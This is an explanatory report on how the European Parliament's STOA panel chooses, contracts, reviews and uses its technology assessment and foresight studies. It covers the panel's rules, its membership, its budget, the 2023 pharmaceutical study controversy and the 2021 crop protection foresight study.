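# How the European Parliament's STOA panel commissions, conducts and uses its studies

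## What is STOA, and how does it choose its topics?

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA, is a group of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who commission studies on new technologies and the policies that might follow from them. The studies are meant to give outside expertise to the Parliament, the European Union's directly elected legislature, which amends and votes on laws about matters such as gene editing, mobile networks and artificial intelligence. The MEPs on the Panel choose the subjects. Universities, institutes and consultancies do most of the research under contract, and parliamentary officials manage the work.

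STOA also holds workshops and an annual lecture. In 2017 it launched the European Science-Media Hub, which trains journalists to report on science, and in 2019 a Centre for AI, which provides material on artificial intelligence to MEPs and the public, according to *European Parliament*, a page kept by EPTA, the network of European parliaments' technology assessment bodies.

### Origins and rules

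In October 1985 Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr on setting up an office for "Scientific and Technological Option Assessment". Parliament's Bureau, which decides on internal organisation, agreed in June 1986. STOA began as a pilot project in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988, according to its *History and mission*. The Bureau adopted the present name on 1 October 2018, but the acronym still stands for the old one, Science and Technology Options Assessment.

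Until January 2003, a series of separate Bureau decisions governed STOA. The Bureau then adopted the first STOA Rules, a single text on the Panel's tasks, membership and projects, and it has revised them many times since. The European Parliament's *STOA-reglement* (2019) is the Dutch version of the text that the Bureau adopted in April 2019 and amended in January and March 2020.

Article 1 of these Rules commits STOA to independent and scientifically neutral studies that are useful to Parliament as a lawmaker. It also distinguishes STOA, which works towards long-term goals, from Parliament's other research services, which write short-term studies on particular sectors. Under Article 2, MEPs do not approve a study's results or vote on them, although the Panel can withhold a report after a negative outside review. MEPs therefore steer a study mainly by choosing its subject.

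### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel has grown with nearly every reform. The rules of 2004 cut it to 15 members, as CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit* reported, and Kuljanic and McCormack (2016) put it at 24 MEPs from eight committees after an enlargement in 2015. By October 2019 it had 25 members, on the figures of Kuljanic and Millar (2019). The 2020 text of the STOA Rules has 27 voting seats. One belongs to the Vice-President of Parliament who is responsible for STOA, and eleven standing committees fill the rest:

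| Committee | Seats |
|---|---|
| Industry, Research and Energy | 6 |
| Employment and Social Affairs | 3 |
| Environment, Public Health and Food Safety | 3 |
| Internal Market and Consumer Protection | 3 |
| Transport and Tourism | 3 |
| Agriculture and Rural Development | 3 |
| Legal Affairs | 1 |
| Culture and Education | 1 |
| Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs | 1 |
| Regional Development | 1 |
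| International Trade | 1 |

Most of the Panel's seats go to committees that deal with industry, work, markets and the environment, which favours members whose daily work is economic regulation. The first six committees in the table hold 21 of the 27 seats. On a proposal to study facial recognition, for example, the committee that handles policing and data protection would have one vote and the transport committee three. The committees for foreign affairs, budgets, and economic and monetary policy have no seats. MEPs do not have to think only of the committee that sent them, however, and a member from the agriculture committee may care a good deal about privacy.

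Article 3 allocates seats by committee, with no quota for political groups, and each committee names its own members for a renewable term of two and a half years. The balance between left and right therefore depends on whom eleven committees choose, and a small group is not guaranteed a place.

It is unclear whether the seats have changed since 2020. Article 9 required a review of the Rules before the end of the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Filote and Furman (2024), in *Linking tech, science & policy*, still counted 27 members in October 2024 (four leaders and 23 others), and EPTA lists 27 members and eleven committees. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, a directory entry last changed in June 2026, lists 28 MEPs from twelve committees. If the directory is right, one more committee has gained a seat. The obvious candidates are Security and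 Defence and Public Health, which are not on the 2020 list and which Parliament decided to set up as full committees in December 2024 (European Parliament, *Amendment of Annex VI*, 2024).

### Leadership and staff

The Panel elects a chair and two vice-chairs, who form the STOA Bureau together with the responsible Vice-President. The STOA Bureau prepares the Panel's meetings and is a different body from Parliament's Bureau.

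The Panel's four leaders all come from Parliament's three centrist groups. At its first meeting after the 2024 elections, on 24 October 2024, the Panel re-elected Christian Ehler of Germany, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), as chair. Lina Gálvez of Spain, from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), became first vice-chair, and Ivars Ijabs of Latvia, from the liberal Renew group, became second vice-chair. The fourth leader is Victor Negrescu of Romania, a Vice-President of Parliament from the S&D group. The European Parliament's *Bureau Notice 11 2024* (2024) made him responsible for STOA in September 2024.

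The leadership appears stable. STOA's *News* listed Negrescu and Ehler in the same posts in July 2025, and the programme in the European Science-Media Hub's *ESMH Summer School 2026* (2026) listed Gálvez as vice-chair. The elected leaders serve for two and a half years, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024), so their terms end in spring 2027.

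Officials from the Scientific Foresight Unit make up the Panel's Secretariat. The unit belongs to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's in-house research department, and EPTA lists Marcus Scheuren as the unit's head. The officials carry out the Panel's decisions but have no vote on them.

### From proposal to decision

STOA's *Projects*, its public account of how it works, defines two kinds of study that can be proposed. Technology assessment examines how a fairly well understood technology affects society and ends in policy options. Scientific foresight explores the widest possible range of effects, including unlikely ones, that an uncertain technology might have over 20 to 50 years, and what they would mean for current law. Foresight has its own steps, but both kinds of study are proposed in the same way.

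Any MEP or body of Parliament may ask the Panel for a study, including a subcommittee or a backbencher whose committee has no members on the Panel.

The proposal then goes to the STOA Bureau. The Rules give the Bureau only the general task of preparing meetings, but according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Panel usually decides on the basis of the Bureau's recommendation. The Bureau's four members therefore have an early and probably strong influence on what the other Panel members approve.

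The Panel meets at least six times a year, and members receive the draft agenda at least a week ahead. The meetings are open to the public, and STOA streams them online. Any MEP may join the discussion and argue for a proposal, but only Panel members may vote on it.

The Panel can accept a proposal, modify it, merge it with another or reject it. STOA describes itself as "sovereign" in the final choice of subjects and in drawing up the project specifications, which set out what the researchers must do. A committee that asks a narrow question may therefore receive a broad study, or one that also covers someone else's question.

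Before it decides, the Panel may consult outside scientists if it thinks their advice is necessary (Article 6). Under Article 5, contracts for such evaluations must bar the evaluators from carrying out other STOA projects themselves, which stops a contractor from recommending a study and then being paid to write it. This safeguard applies only when the Panel asks for an evaluation.

If the Panel approves a study but the responsible Vice-President has voted against it, the study needs the consent of Parliament's Bureau, on which the Vice-President sits but most Panel members do not. The Vice-President therefore cannot block a study alone. The Rules do not limit the grounds for opposing a study, which might include its cost or political sensitivity. Under Article 6, the proposer has no similar appeal when the Panel rejects a proposal, even if the Vice-President supported it.

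### How much do the criteria constrain the choice?

Article 6 has four criteria for judging a proposal. As STOA's English page explains them, the Panel considers:

- how relevant the subject is to what Parliament does;
- how much interest the proposal has for science and technology;
- how important it is strategically, and how well it fits the priorities that the Panel has set;
- what scientific evidence is available on the same subject.

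The criteria have no weights, scores or minimum standard, and the Panel does not have to explain in writing how a proposal met them. Each criterion is also rather loose.

The relevance criterion excludes few topics, because Parliament legislates on most of what a technology could affect. The second criterion might exclude more, but its wording varies. The Dutch text refers to a proposal's scientific and technological *character*, which sounds like a condition that a subject either meets or fails, while STOA's English page uses the word "interest", which is a matter of degree and taste.

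The third criterion depends on priorities that the Panel sets for itself. In February 2020 it adopted three themes: artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies, the Green Deal (the EU's programme of climate and environmental policy), and quality of life. It also adopted four "horizontal" priorities: science, technology and innovation; societal and ethical challenges; economic challenges; and legal challenges. Almost any technology study would seem to fit at least one of these seven. Apparently for this reason, the Panel decided in November 2022 to concentrate on health and quality of life, climate and the Green Deal, and digitalisation and AI. It only encouraged members to align their proposals with these subjects, as STOA puts it. Both decisions date from the last parliamentary term.

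The fourth criterion is ambiguous. When there is already plenty of evidence on a subject, supporters of a proposed study could cite the criterion because researchers would have solid material to work from, and opponents could cite it because the study might repeat an earlier one. The Rules do not settle which reading is right.

STOA's record in the last term suggests that the Panel interprets the criteria broadly. In 2022 it launched a forum for academic freedom, with studies and conferences, which Filote and Furman count among its main achievements of the term. Academic freedom matters to science, but it is not a technology and fits the Panel's three themes only loosely.

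### Proposals in practice

On 18 January 2024, for example, the Panel approved a foresight study on how to design the next Framework Programme, the multi-year scheme through which the EU funds research. Patrizia Toia, an Italian S&D member of the Panel, had proposed the study, whose title framed the choice as "evolution or disruption". The minutes (STOA, 2024, with the year misprinted as 2023 in the heading) have one sentence on the outcome, which states that the Panel discussed and approved the proposal. They don't mention a vote count, objections, outside advice or the four criteria.

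The list of participants includes ten of the Panel's 27 members, Toia among them. The minutes give a political group for six of the ten: three from S&D, two from Renew and one from the EPP. In the same ninety-minute meeting, the Panel also questioned the head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and endorsed new guidelines for conducting and publishing studies. The guidelines followed a row over a withdrawn report on pharmaceuticals, which Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023) had covered. So a fairly small group that includes the proposer can commit STOA to a study and leave little record of its reasons.

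Toia's subject was clearly relevant, since Parliament would have to legislate on the new programme, but it met the other criteria less well. The study was about research funding rather than a particular technology. It matched the broad 2020 priority of science, technology and innovation, but none of the three topics that the Panel had singled out in 2022. It also fit the foresight label only loosely, because the next programme was due to start four years later, in 2028, and STOA defines foresight as looking 20 to 50 years ahead. The study may still have been a good choice, since MEPs may find one that arrives before a big funding law more useful than one about the 2050s. But its approval suggests that the Panel uses the criteria more to guide discussion than to screen out proposals. How often the Panel rejects proposals would be a better test, but one set of minutes recording one approval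 cannot show that.

Committees are the other source of topics. For the Panel's meeting of 27 November 2025, STOA announced an "ITRE report" on direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. ITRE is the industry and research committee and has the most seats on the Panel. The label suggests that it requested the report.

Defence was not among STOA's priorities in 2020 or 2022. The security and defence subcommittee could request studies like any other body of Parliament, but it had no seat on the Panel under the 2020 text. The subject has still reached the agenda. On 26 November 2026, researchers from the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, a consultancy, were due to present a STOA study on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. They examined seven groups of technologies, including semiconductors, AI, quantum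 computing and biotechnology, over the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend that the EU prioritise such technologies in its 2028–2034 budget, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026).

Workshops can take up a subject faster. On 30 June 2026 STOA held one on new genomic techniques, precise methods of altering an organism's DNA. Panel member Ana Vasconcelos opened and closed it. The programme in EPRS's *Europe's future after embracing New Genomic Techniques* (2026) included a biotechnology trade association and an investment firm, and one of the two panels covered implementing the EU's new rules on these techniques. Carbon removal, dual-use technology and gene editing all have a strong industrial side, as one would expect from a Panel on which the industry committee has twice as many seats as any other, but three subjects are too few to prove the connection.

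## How are outside experts hired, and who checks their work?

Once the Panel has approved a study, parliamentary officials usually look for an outside institution or individual researcher to write it under contract. The Panel requests the contract, but an authorising officer, the official responsible for the spending, concludes it.

Officials can hire outside experts through a framework contract or a direct contract. For a framework contract, Parliament holds an open tender every few years, selects a pool of contractors and then asks them for individual studies as needed. A direct contract is a small, one-off agreement that officials negotiate with a single candidate.

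### The framework contract

Under Article 5 of the European Parliament's STOA Rules, framework contracts are the normal way to hire outside experts. The 2004 rules introduced open tendering. Before that, CORDIS reported, Parliament published calls for experts to express their interest.

A framework contractor must be able to draw on scientific institutes in several EU countries. It manages the project, analyses the science, sets out scenarios and policy options, and presents the results in terms lay readers can follow. It may subcontract part of the work if the Panel agrees beforehand and the subcontractor meets the same standards. A contract can reserve up to 15% of its price for publicising the study.

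The framework contract that ran from 2018 to 2022 is the best documented. The European Parliament divided it into five subject lots worth €598,000 each, or €2.99 million in all, according to the award notice, *Multiple framework service contract in 5 lots*. Quality counted for 67% of a bid's score and price for 33%. Only bids that scored at least 65 out of 100 for quality went on to the price comparison.

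Parliament signed the contracts on 16 July 2018:

| Lot | Bids | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Eco-efficient transport and modern energy solutions | 3 | Tecnalia, KIT |
| Sustainable management of natural resources | 6 | Adelphi Consult, Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, KIT, Veteffect, VDI Technologiezentrum |
| Potentials and challenges of the information society | 6 | Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, Iclaves, KIT, VDI Technologiezentrum, IDATE |
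| Health and new technologies in the life sciences | 3 | Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, VDI Technologiezentrum, KIT |
| Science policy, communication and global networking | 3 | Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, KIT, VDI Technologiezentrum |

The notice lists 18 contracts under this framework, which went to eight organisations. The European Parliament's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022) instead describes it as a framework with 18 contractors. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a German research university, won a place in all five lots. The Joint Institute for Innovation Policy and VDI Technologiezentrum each won places in four, so these three organisations held 13 of the 18 contracts.

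Parliament accepted 18 of the 21 bids it received in the tender, including every bid in the health and science policy lots, so any real competition had to come later, when STOA wanted a particular study. The annual report refers to "reopening the framework contract", which probably means that the contractors in a lot bid against each other for each study. Even then, a transport or energy study could attract at most two bids.

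The lots were also out of date for part of the contract. They closely follow the five priority areas that EPTA listed for STOA in 2017, but the Panel replaced those priorities in February 2020. Artificial intelligence headed the new list but had no lot of its own. It would most naturally have come under the information society lot, whose description covers cybersecurity, cloud computing and the Internet of Things but does not mention AI. The description was not meant to be exhaustive, so STOA could presumably still order AI studies under that lot.

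### KIT and the European Technology Assessment Group

KIT worked for STOA well before 2018. Its Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) has coordinated the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG), a consortium of technology assessment institutes, since 2005. Through ETAG, ITAS has supplied STOA with briefings, in-depth analyses and full studies, including two that STOA published in 2021, one on deepfakes and one on hydrogen in European industry.

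A consortium like this is a natural way to meet the requirement for expertise from several countries. However, the award notice lists KIT without its partners and does not mark any of the 18 contracts as an award to a group, so more institutes probably worked on STOA's studies than the eight names suggest.

ETAG kept its place when a new framework replaced the 2018 one, as ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament* (2023) announced in May 2023. Miltos Ladikas, who coordinates the work for STOA at ITAS, predicted there that technological sovereignty, resilience to disruption and the gap between science and industry would be at the top of STOA's agenda. ITAS can't put a subject on that agenda, because proposals come from MEPs and bodies of Parliament. But after so many years it knows STOA very well, which is useful to the panel and must be hard for a new bidder to match.

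Much less is public about the new framework, which has the reference EPRS/STOA/SER/22/013. A tender listing, the European Parliament's *Multiple Framework Service Contract for the Provision of External Expertise*, describes the framework as covering technology options assessment, scientific foresight and related services. The listing marks the contract as awarded but doesn't give its value or name the winners. ETAG is the only contractor that can be named with confidence. If the framework runs for four years, as the previous one did, it will expire in 2027.

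### What STOA spends, and by which route

STOA now publishes fewer studies than it did at the start of the decade. It published 21 studies in 2021 and, according to the Institute of Solid State Physics, University of Latvia, 14 in 2022. In 2024 it published 13 studies and one briefing, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025). The European elections may partly explain the low figure for 2024, since the new Panel did not meet until late October.

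STOA's annual reports are supposed to cover its use of its budget as well as its activities, according to the European Parliament's *Annual reports*. In 2021, the latest year with available spending figures, STOA committed €428,120 of the €650,000 it could spend, or 66%. That year it launched 15 studies by direct contract and two under the framework, one in the transport and energy lot and one in the information society lot.

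| Use of the money | Share | Amount | Studies | Average per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework contract | 41.2% | €176,400 | 2 | €88,200 |
| Direct contracts | 40.5% | €173,400 | 15 | €11,600 |
| Cooperation | 18.0% | €77,100 | | |
| Peer review | 0.3% | €1,300 | | |

STOA published the total and the percentages. The amounts and averages are calculated from them, assuming that the percentages are shares of the €428,120. They are rough because the total includes workshops, which have no separate line, and the two study lines may include some of the workshop costs.

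Even so, a framework study cost between seven and eight times as much as a direct one. At an assumed rate of €600 a day, the €11,600 for a direct study pays for about four weeks of one person's time, and the €88,200 for a framework study pays for about seven months. STOA's website labels both "study", although a month's work by one expert is more likely to be a review of existing research than a new investigation.

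The award notice for the 2018 framework called it the intended "main source of external expertise". In 2021 it was narrowly the main source by value, but a minor one by number of studies. According to the annual report, direct contracts involve a simpler procedure and officials can set them up more quickly. This speed matters when MEPs are already amending a bill. However, no other bidder competes for a direct contract, and the Rules' requirement for institutes from several countries applies only to framework contractors.

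A lack of money does not seem to have pushed STOA towards the cheaper route. In 2021 it left about €221,900 unspent, enough for two more framework studies at that year's average cost. The framework could also have covered more studies, since its €2.99 million came to almost €750,000 a year, more than STOA's entire budget for outside expertise.

One year is weak evidence of a regular practice, and 2021 was a pandemic year in which STOA held its events online. Prices have probably risen since. In February 2026, Parliament raised the ceiling of a research framework that STOA does not run, partly because studies had cost more than forecast, according to the European Parliament's *EPRS/DIRB/SER/25/022N Negotiated procedure without publication of a contract notice* (2026).

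### Who reviews a finished study?

Article 6 of the Rules lets the STOA Panel send a study to independent outside scientists for peer review if it thinks this necessary. The Panel may delay publication until the review arrives and may publish the review alongside the study. If the review is negative, the Panel may decide not to publish the study.

Reviewers whom Parliament hires may not carry out other STOA projects. The same ban applies to experts who assess proposals, for a similar reason. It prevents STOA contractors from reviewing a rival's work, or going easy on a rival in the hope of the same treatment later. But technology assessment is a small field, and an institute that wants STOA's research contracts has a good reason to turn down a review worth a few hundred euros.

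Under Article 2, STOA must publish, without a vote, every study that a contractor has carried out in line with the contract, unless the study receives a negative review. This protects authors whose conclusions are unwelcome. However, someone must judge whether the contractor has delivered what was agreed, and the Rules do not specify who does this or when a draft becomes a finished study.

STOA spent about €1,300 on peer review in 2021, or 0.3% of the total in its accounts. It launched 17 studies and published 21 that year, so paid outside review was clearly not routine. Unpaid reviews would not appear in the accounts, and contractors may have their own checks.

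The Panel itself provides a more regular check. Contractors must keep it informed of interim results, and they present their studies at its public meetings, where MEPs can question them. These questions could affect the text before it is complete. For example, one study's authors presented their results to the Panel on 16 March 2023, and the complete version incorporated the members' suggestions and comments (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023).

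MEPs who read a draft can tell the authors which options are already in a bill, or which passages a busy colleague would not understand. They are less suited to judging methods, and some have a stake in the conclusions.

### The pharmaceutical study of 2023

These two roles collided in autumn 2023 over a study of pharmaceutical innovation and access to medicines. Parliament was then working on a contested reform of EU pharmaceutical law. Pernille Weiss, an EPP member of the Panel, was also one of Parliament's rapporteurs for the reform, the MEPs who draft its position. Her draft was closer to the industry's view than the study's conclusions were, according to the news outlet Science|Business, which reported the following sequence:

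- **19 October:** The authors presented the study to the Panel.
- **26 October:** The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the industry's lobby group, sent comments on it to the Secretariat, to Weiss and to the Panel's chair, Christian Ehler, who also belongs to the EPP. The authors received the comments as well.
- **27 October:** The study appeared online.
- **Three days later:** STOA took it down.
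- **23 November:** STOA published the final version, with an added section of questions and answers.

The Secretariat blamed a "clerical error", saying that someone had published a draft before the authors had dealt with questions from Panel members. Weiss and Ehler had each sent several. On EFPIA's letter, the Secretariat said that STOA often receives unsolicited comments from third parties and passes them to authors for information only.

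Transparency campaigners quoted by Politico asked whether political pressure from Weiss and Ehler was the real reason for the removal. Several Panel members argued at the meeting of 23 November that the Rules gave no basis for a delay because nobody had requested a peer review. Maria Manuel Leitão Marques of the S&D group warned of "a dangerous loophole" if any member could hold up a study by disagreeing with its conclusions. Michèle Rivasi, a Green MEP, asked whether the head of STOA's administration had taken the decision alone.

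Weiss and Ehler asked mostly about the authors' method and the evidence for their recommendations. A peer reviewer would ask the same questions, and a study meant to inform a major law should be able to answer them. EFPIA likewise defended its comments as expert opinion, and said it wanted a process in which such opinion is "openly shared and discussed".

The sequence fits the Secretariat's explanation fairly well. EFPIA's comments arrived the day before publication and did not prevent it, which suggests confusion more than a plan to suppress the study. STOA also restored the study within a month, and the only change Science|Business described was the addition of questions and answers. None of this rules out pressure between 27 October and the removal. At least some of the unanswered questions came from an MEP who was drafting Parliament's position on the law the study was about, and STOA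 had no written rule allowing such questions to delay publication.

The Panel had a proper way to address doubts about method, which was an outside review, but nobody used it. A review would also have delayed the study, quite possibly for longer than three and a half weeks. But the Panel would have decided to hold it under Article 6, and a scientist with no part in the legislation would have judged the method.

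Marc Botenga, an MEP outside the Panel, instead suggested giving every political group a seat on it, which the Rules do not guarantee. This might have made the decision look less partisan, since more groups would have been represented, but it would not have settled whether a member's questions can delay a study.

### The guidelines of 2024

STOA responded by drafting guidelines for conducting and publishing studies. On 14 December 2023 Ehler told the Panel that staff agreed the process needed to be clearer and more transparent. They also agreed that STOA should publish any documents Panel members receive in connection with a presentation. Such a rule might have made EFPIA's letter public from the start.

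The members themselves disagreed about what their questions are for. Some thought that MEPs should stay out of the academic work and ask only political questions, so that the authors' answers help them as policymakers. Others wanted to ask questions that would improve the study. The draft left three decisions to the Panel:

- whether it should have a role in assuring academic quality;
- whether members should have a say in when a study is ready for publication;
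- whether the lead Panel member, the MEP assigned to a study, should take part in its development before the presentation.

The last of these could matter most in practice. An MEP who works with the authors from early on can catch a misunderstanding before it wastes months of work. But the MEP can also steer the study in private, whereas questions at a Panel meeting are public.

The Panel endorsed the guidelines on 18 January 2024. Marc Angel, an S&D member from Luxembourg, summarised how they came about, and the Panel discussed open questions from Lina Gálvez. Ehler, Weiss and Leitão Marques were present. The minutes (STOA, 2024) do not include the guidelines' text or record how the Panel resolved the three decisions. The guidelines rank below the STOA Rules, which only Parliament's Bureau can change.

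Six weeks later, on 29 February 2024, the Panel considered two studies of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Brigida Blasi presented one on how the programme protects academic freedom. According to STOA's minutes, the Panel asked the Secretariat to send her the members' written questions and then finalise the study for publication. Written questions so had a recognised place before publication, which they had lacked the previous autumn. The minutes do not show whether she had to answer the questions before publication, or whether STOA would publish her answers.

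Haya Al-Ajlani and Michele Delera presented the other study, a strategic assessment of selected parts of the programme. Although they had presented only preliminary findings, the Panel asked the Secretariat to finalise the text, this time without any mention of written questions. The minutes list five of the Panel's 27 members as present and mention no outside review of either study.

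## How does STOA do foresight, and what are its short formats?

STOA's method for its foresight studies, the ones that look decades ahead, dates from 2015.

At the end of the 2009–2014 parliamentary term, the Panel decided to seek recognition as Parliament's permanent scientific adviser, with an explicit role in foresight. EPRS then set up a foresight service within the Scientific Foresight Unit. Lieve Van Woensel, an official there, worked with Darja Vrščaj to draw up a six-step method, which the Panel discussed in Strasbourg on 15 January 2015. Van Woensel and Vrščaj were mainly concerned with side effects. Cars, for instance, shorten journeys but also pollute and cause accidents.

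The service's first report came out the same month and covered "ten technologies that could change our lives", including autonomous vehicles, graphene and 3D printing, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Parliament's science panel will promote 'evidence-based policy-making'*. Pilot studies on robotics and assistive technologies followed.

### The six steps

The Panel first chooses a topic, preferably one that could disrupt society. Researchers then survey the technology, including developments that may still be some way off.

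In the third step, social scientists and stakeholders discuss the possible effects with technical experts in a facilitated brainstorming session. They usually produce long lists of hopes and fears (Van Woensel and Joseph, 2017, in *Foresight*). Professional scenario developers then help turn these lists into a set of scenarios, imagined futures that are deliberately different from one another.

The fifth step is backcasting, which means working back from the scenarios to today's decisions and laws. STOA uses it to stress-test laws, since one that would work in only one of four futures may need amending. Backcasting more often starts from a goal, as Erokhin defines it in *Bridging Time Horizons*, but STOA works back from several futures, including some that nobody wants.

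Finally, MEPs receive a list of opportunities and challenges, along with legal and ethical reflections, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. STOA also approaches the relevant committees and arranges for the experts to present their results to them, EPTA notes.

### STEEPED and the unlikely effects

People in a brainstorming session tend to talk about what they know. To widen the discussion, STOA uses a checklist called STEEPED, which stands for social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic effects. In a session on self-driving cars, the economic heading might prompt people to discuss taxi drivers' jobs, and the demographic heading might prompt them to discuss older people who could stay in remote villages after they stop driving. The checklist has no letter for law, presumably because STOA considers it later, during backcasting.

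The checklist is also meant to identify "soft impacts", which are hard to measure or to blame on anyone. Van Woensel and Vrščaj give the example of a self-driving car that takes a child to school alone. If its security fails, it is unclear who is responsible.

STOA includes unlikely effects because it wants MEPs to be prepared, which does not require predicting what will happen. An unlikely effect may still deserve attention if it would do great harm or be hard to reverse. But a long list of hopes and fears does little to help MEPs set priorities unless someone also estimates how likely each one is.

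### The 2021 manual and the choice of stakeholders

STOA set out its methodology in a 2021 manual, *Guidelines for foresight-based policy analysis*. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes the approach as inclusive, participatory and interdisciplinary, meaning that it should involve a broad range of stakeholders, let them discuss future concerns with each other, and draw on several disciplines in both the technical work and the analysis of stakeholders' views.

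Two companion publications covered online stakeholder engagement and horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change. According to EPTA's *A framework for foresight intelligence*, STOA lacks the working structure, staff and expertise to scan continuously. It therefore used Futures Platform, a commercial-style trends service that combines AI tools with foresight experts, to produce five reports on subjects such as food, geoengineering and the world after Covid-19. STOA can buy such a scan when it needs one, but may miss trends that emerge between scans.

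STOA has also used STEEPED, a checklist of subjects, to select stakeholders. In *Reflections on Applying Systems Thinking to Stakeholder Mapping*, Amuso and Van Woensel (2025) review ten years of this practice. They argue that foresight depends largely on the expertise and lived experience that stakeholders can contribute. They consider STEEPED a robust basis for analysis, but say it does not address people's affiliations, characteristics and relations with each other directly enough. They propose a new checklist that adds these points.

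An organiser could find one speaker for each of the seven headings and still have seven people who depend on the same industry.

### One study, step by step

STOA used this method in its study of crop protection, which ran from October 2019 to February 2021 (EPTA, *The future of crop protection in Europe*). The study examined how European farmers could control pests, diseases and weeds sustainably without losing food production or income. The consultancy VetEffecT led the framework contract, and researchers at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands wrote the study. The main report, *The future of crop protection in Europe* (Bremmer, Riemens and Reinders, 2021), sets out the policy options, and an appendix (Reinders, Bremmer and Riemens, 2021) covers the scenarios and stakeholders.

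| Step | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | STOA, after a workshop in March 2019 and a background report by KU Leuven | A commission to study farmers' options |
| Survey of the technology | Wageningen researchers | A review of current and emerging practices |
| Scenarios | Wageningen researchers, with the firms Future Impacts and Denamics | Four versions of European farming in 2050 |
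| Possible effects | 29 stakeholders and experts | Hopes and fears for each scenario |
| Backcasting | Wageningen researchers | Policy options and their fit with the law |
| Presentation | The Panel, on 4 December 2020 | A request for figures on cost |

The third and fourth steps happened in reverse order. In the standard method, participants explore the effects first, and the scenarios are based on their discussion. Here the four scenarios were ready before the participants met, so participants could comment on them but had little chance to suggest another.

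To build the scenarios, the team chose a set of key factors under the STEEPED headings and described several ways each might develop by 2050. They scored how consistent these projections were with each other. The ScenLab software then used the average scores to find bundles of projections that could plausibly occur together, and the team wrote these up as stories.

The scenarios differ mainly in whether farmers grow varieties bred with new genetic techniques and whether they can rely on biocontrol, which uses living organisms or natural substances against pests.

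| Scenario | New breeding techniques | Biocontrol |
|---|---|---|
| Status Quo | Not used in the EU | Limited |
| Mitigation of Impacts | Not used in the EU | Widespread |
| Pragmatic Adaptation | Widespread | Limited |
| Disruptive Shift to Sustainability | Widespread | Widespread |

The participants met online on 16 June 2020 for three and a half hours. They split into three groups, and each group discussed two scenarios and wrote down what farmers, consumers, industry and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) might hope for or fear. The Status Quo scenario produced the most fears, such as continued dependence on chemical pesticides. Participants saw the most opportunities in the Disruptive scenario, though they worried about the investment and skills it would need.

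That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the Disruptive scenario also includes a good deal of luck. It follows a farmer called Baker, who hasn't used pesticides for years. Temperatures have stopped rising after a one-degree increase, trust between EU countries has grown "tremendously", and farm prices are good and stable. In Pragmatic Adaptation, the climate has warmed by more than two degrees. Europe's choice of pest control could not cause that difference in warming. Some of this is unavoidable because a scenario has to describe a whole world, but it makes a preference for one scenario poor evidence for its farming policy.

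The backcasting was also fairly loose. The Disruptive scenario ends with a list of policies, such as full acceptance of modern breeding techniques and stricter registration of pesticides. But the main report arranges its options by farming practice and does not test each law against each of the four futures. Bremmer and colleagues could probably have reached most of the options from the technology survey alone. Foresight has this weakness more widely, and Velasco, Popper and Miles (2021), in *Repositioning People in Creative Futures*, call for more research on how its practitioners arrive at recommendations.

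Herbert Dorfmann, an Italian EPP member, was lead Panel member for the study. At the last step, when the Panel heard the results, its members wanted to know what the options would cost, and Eva Kaili, then chair, asked for an analysis that reflected regional differences (Van Woensel and Fernández Álvarez, 2021). STOA then published a follow-up study that sorted EU countries into four clusters by their average crop protection costs and main type of plant production. *The cost of alternative crop protection practices* (Van Woensel and Pierer, 2021) summarised it that September, seven months after the original came out.

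STOA adapts the method to the subject. Its study of genome editing in plants (STOA, 2021) used a workshop and an online survey, which asked stakeholders for arguments for and against several hypothetical ways of regulating the technique. STOA borrowed these "scenarios" from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute. Because they were alternative rules, they were much closer to an MEP's daily work than a story about 2050 would be.

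### Who was in the room?

The participant list for the crop protection workshop names eleven organisations as stakeholders and experts. Three are universities, including Wageningen itself. Seven of the other eight represent farmers, food companies or the makers of pesticides, biocontrol products and machinery, and the last is the environmental group WWF. An adviser to the Greens on the agriculture committee also attended. Neither the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against pesticides, nor any consumer organisation is on the list, though the organisers may have invited them.

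The appendix's list of consumers' hopes and fears therefore mostly records what other people thought consumers would feel. Reinders and colleagues acknowledge that some groups had few or no representatives. They regard the format as a partial remedy, since anyone could contribute ideas on behalf of any group. As is normal in such workshops, they left comments unattributed to encourage a free exchange between equals, so a reader can't tell whether a fear about pesticide companies' profits came from a pesticide company.

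The appendix includes a review of published research on what consumers think about pesticides and how much they would pay to avoid them. This review is probably a better source on consumers than the workshop.

Van Woensel argues that foresight helps to correct bias. The notes to her SAPEA podcast interview, *Lieve Van Woensel on foresight* (2022), present it as a way for scientific advisers to check their blind spots and recognise their own biases. This seems right, since an agronomist who has to consider ethics and demography will notice things that an ordinary literature review would miss. But the agronomist may not notice that a consumer group is missing, and Amuso and Van Woensel's proposed checklist seems better suited to that problem.

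### Can anyone check a scenario?

The Wageningen team's scenarios were "explorative" rather than forecasts, but the main report blurs this distinction. At the workshop, some participants feared that farming would become an unattractive career under Status Quo because it would offer so little innovation. Others disagreed and thought that farmers could still adopt alternative methods and resistant varieties. In the main report, Bremmer and colleagues leave out this disagreement and predict that under the equivalent policy option, which keeps the present law, agriculture "will not be seen as an attractive career".

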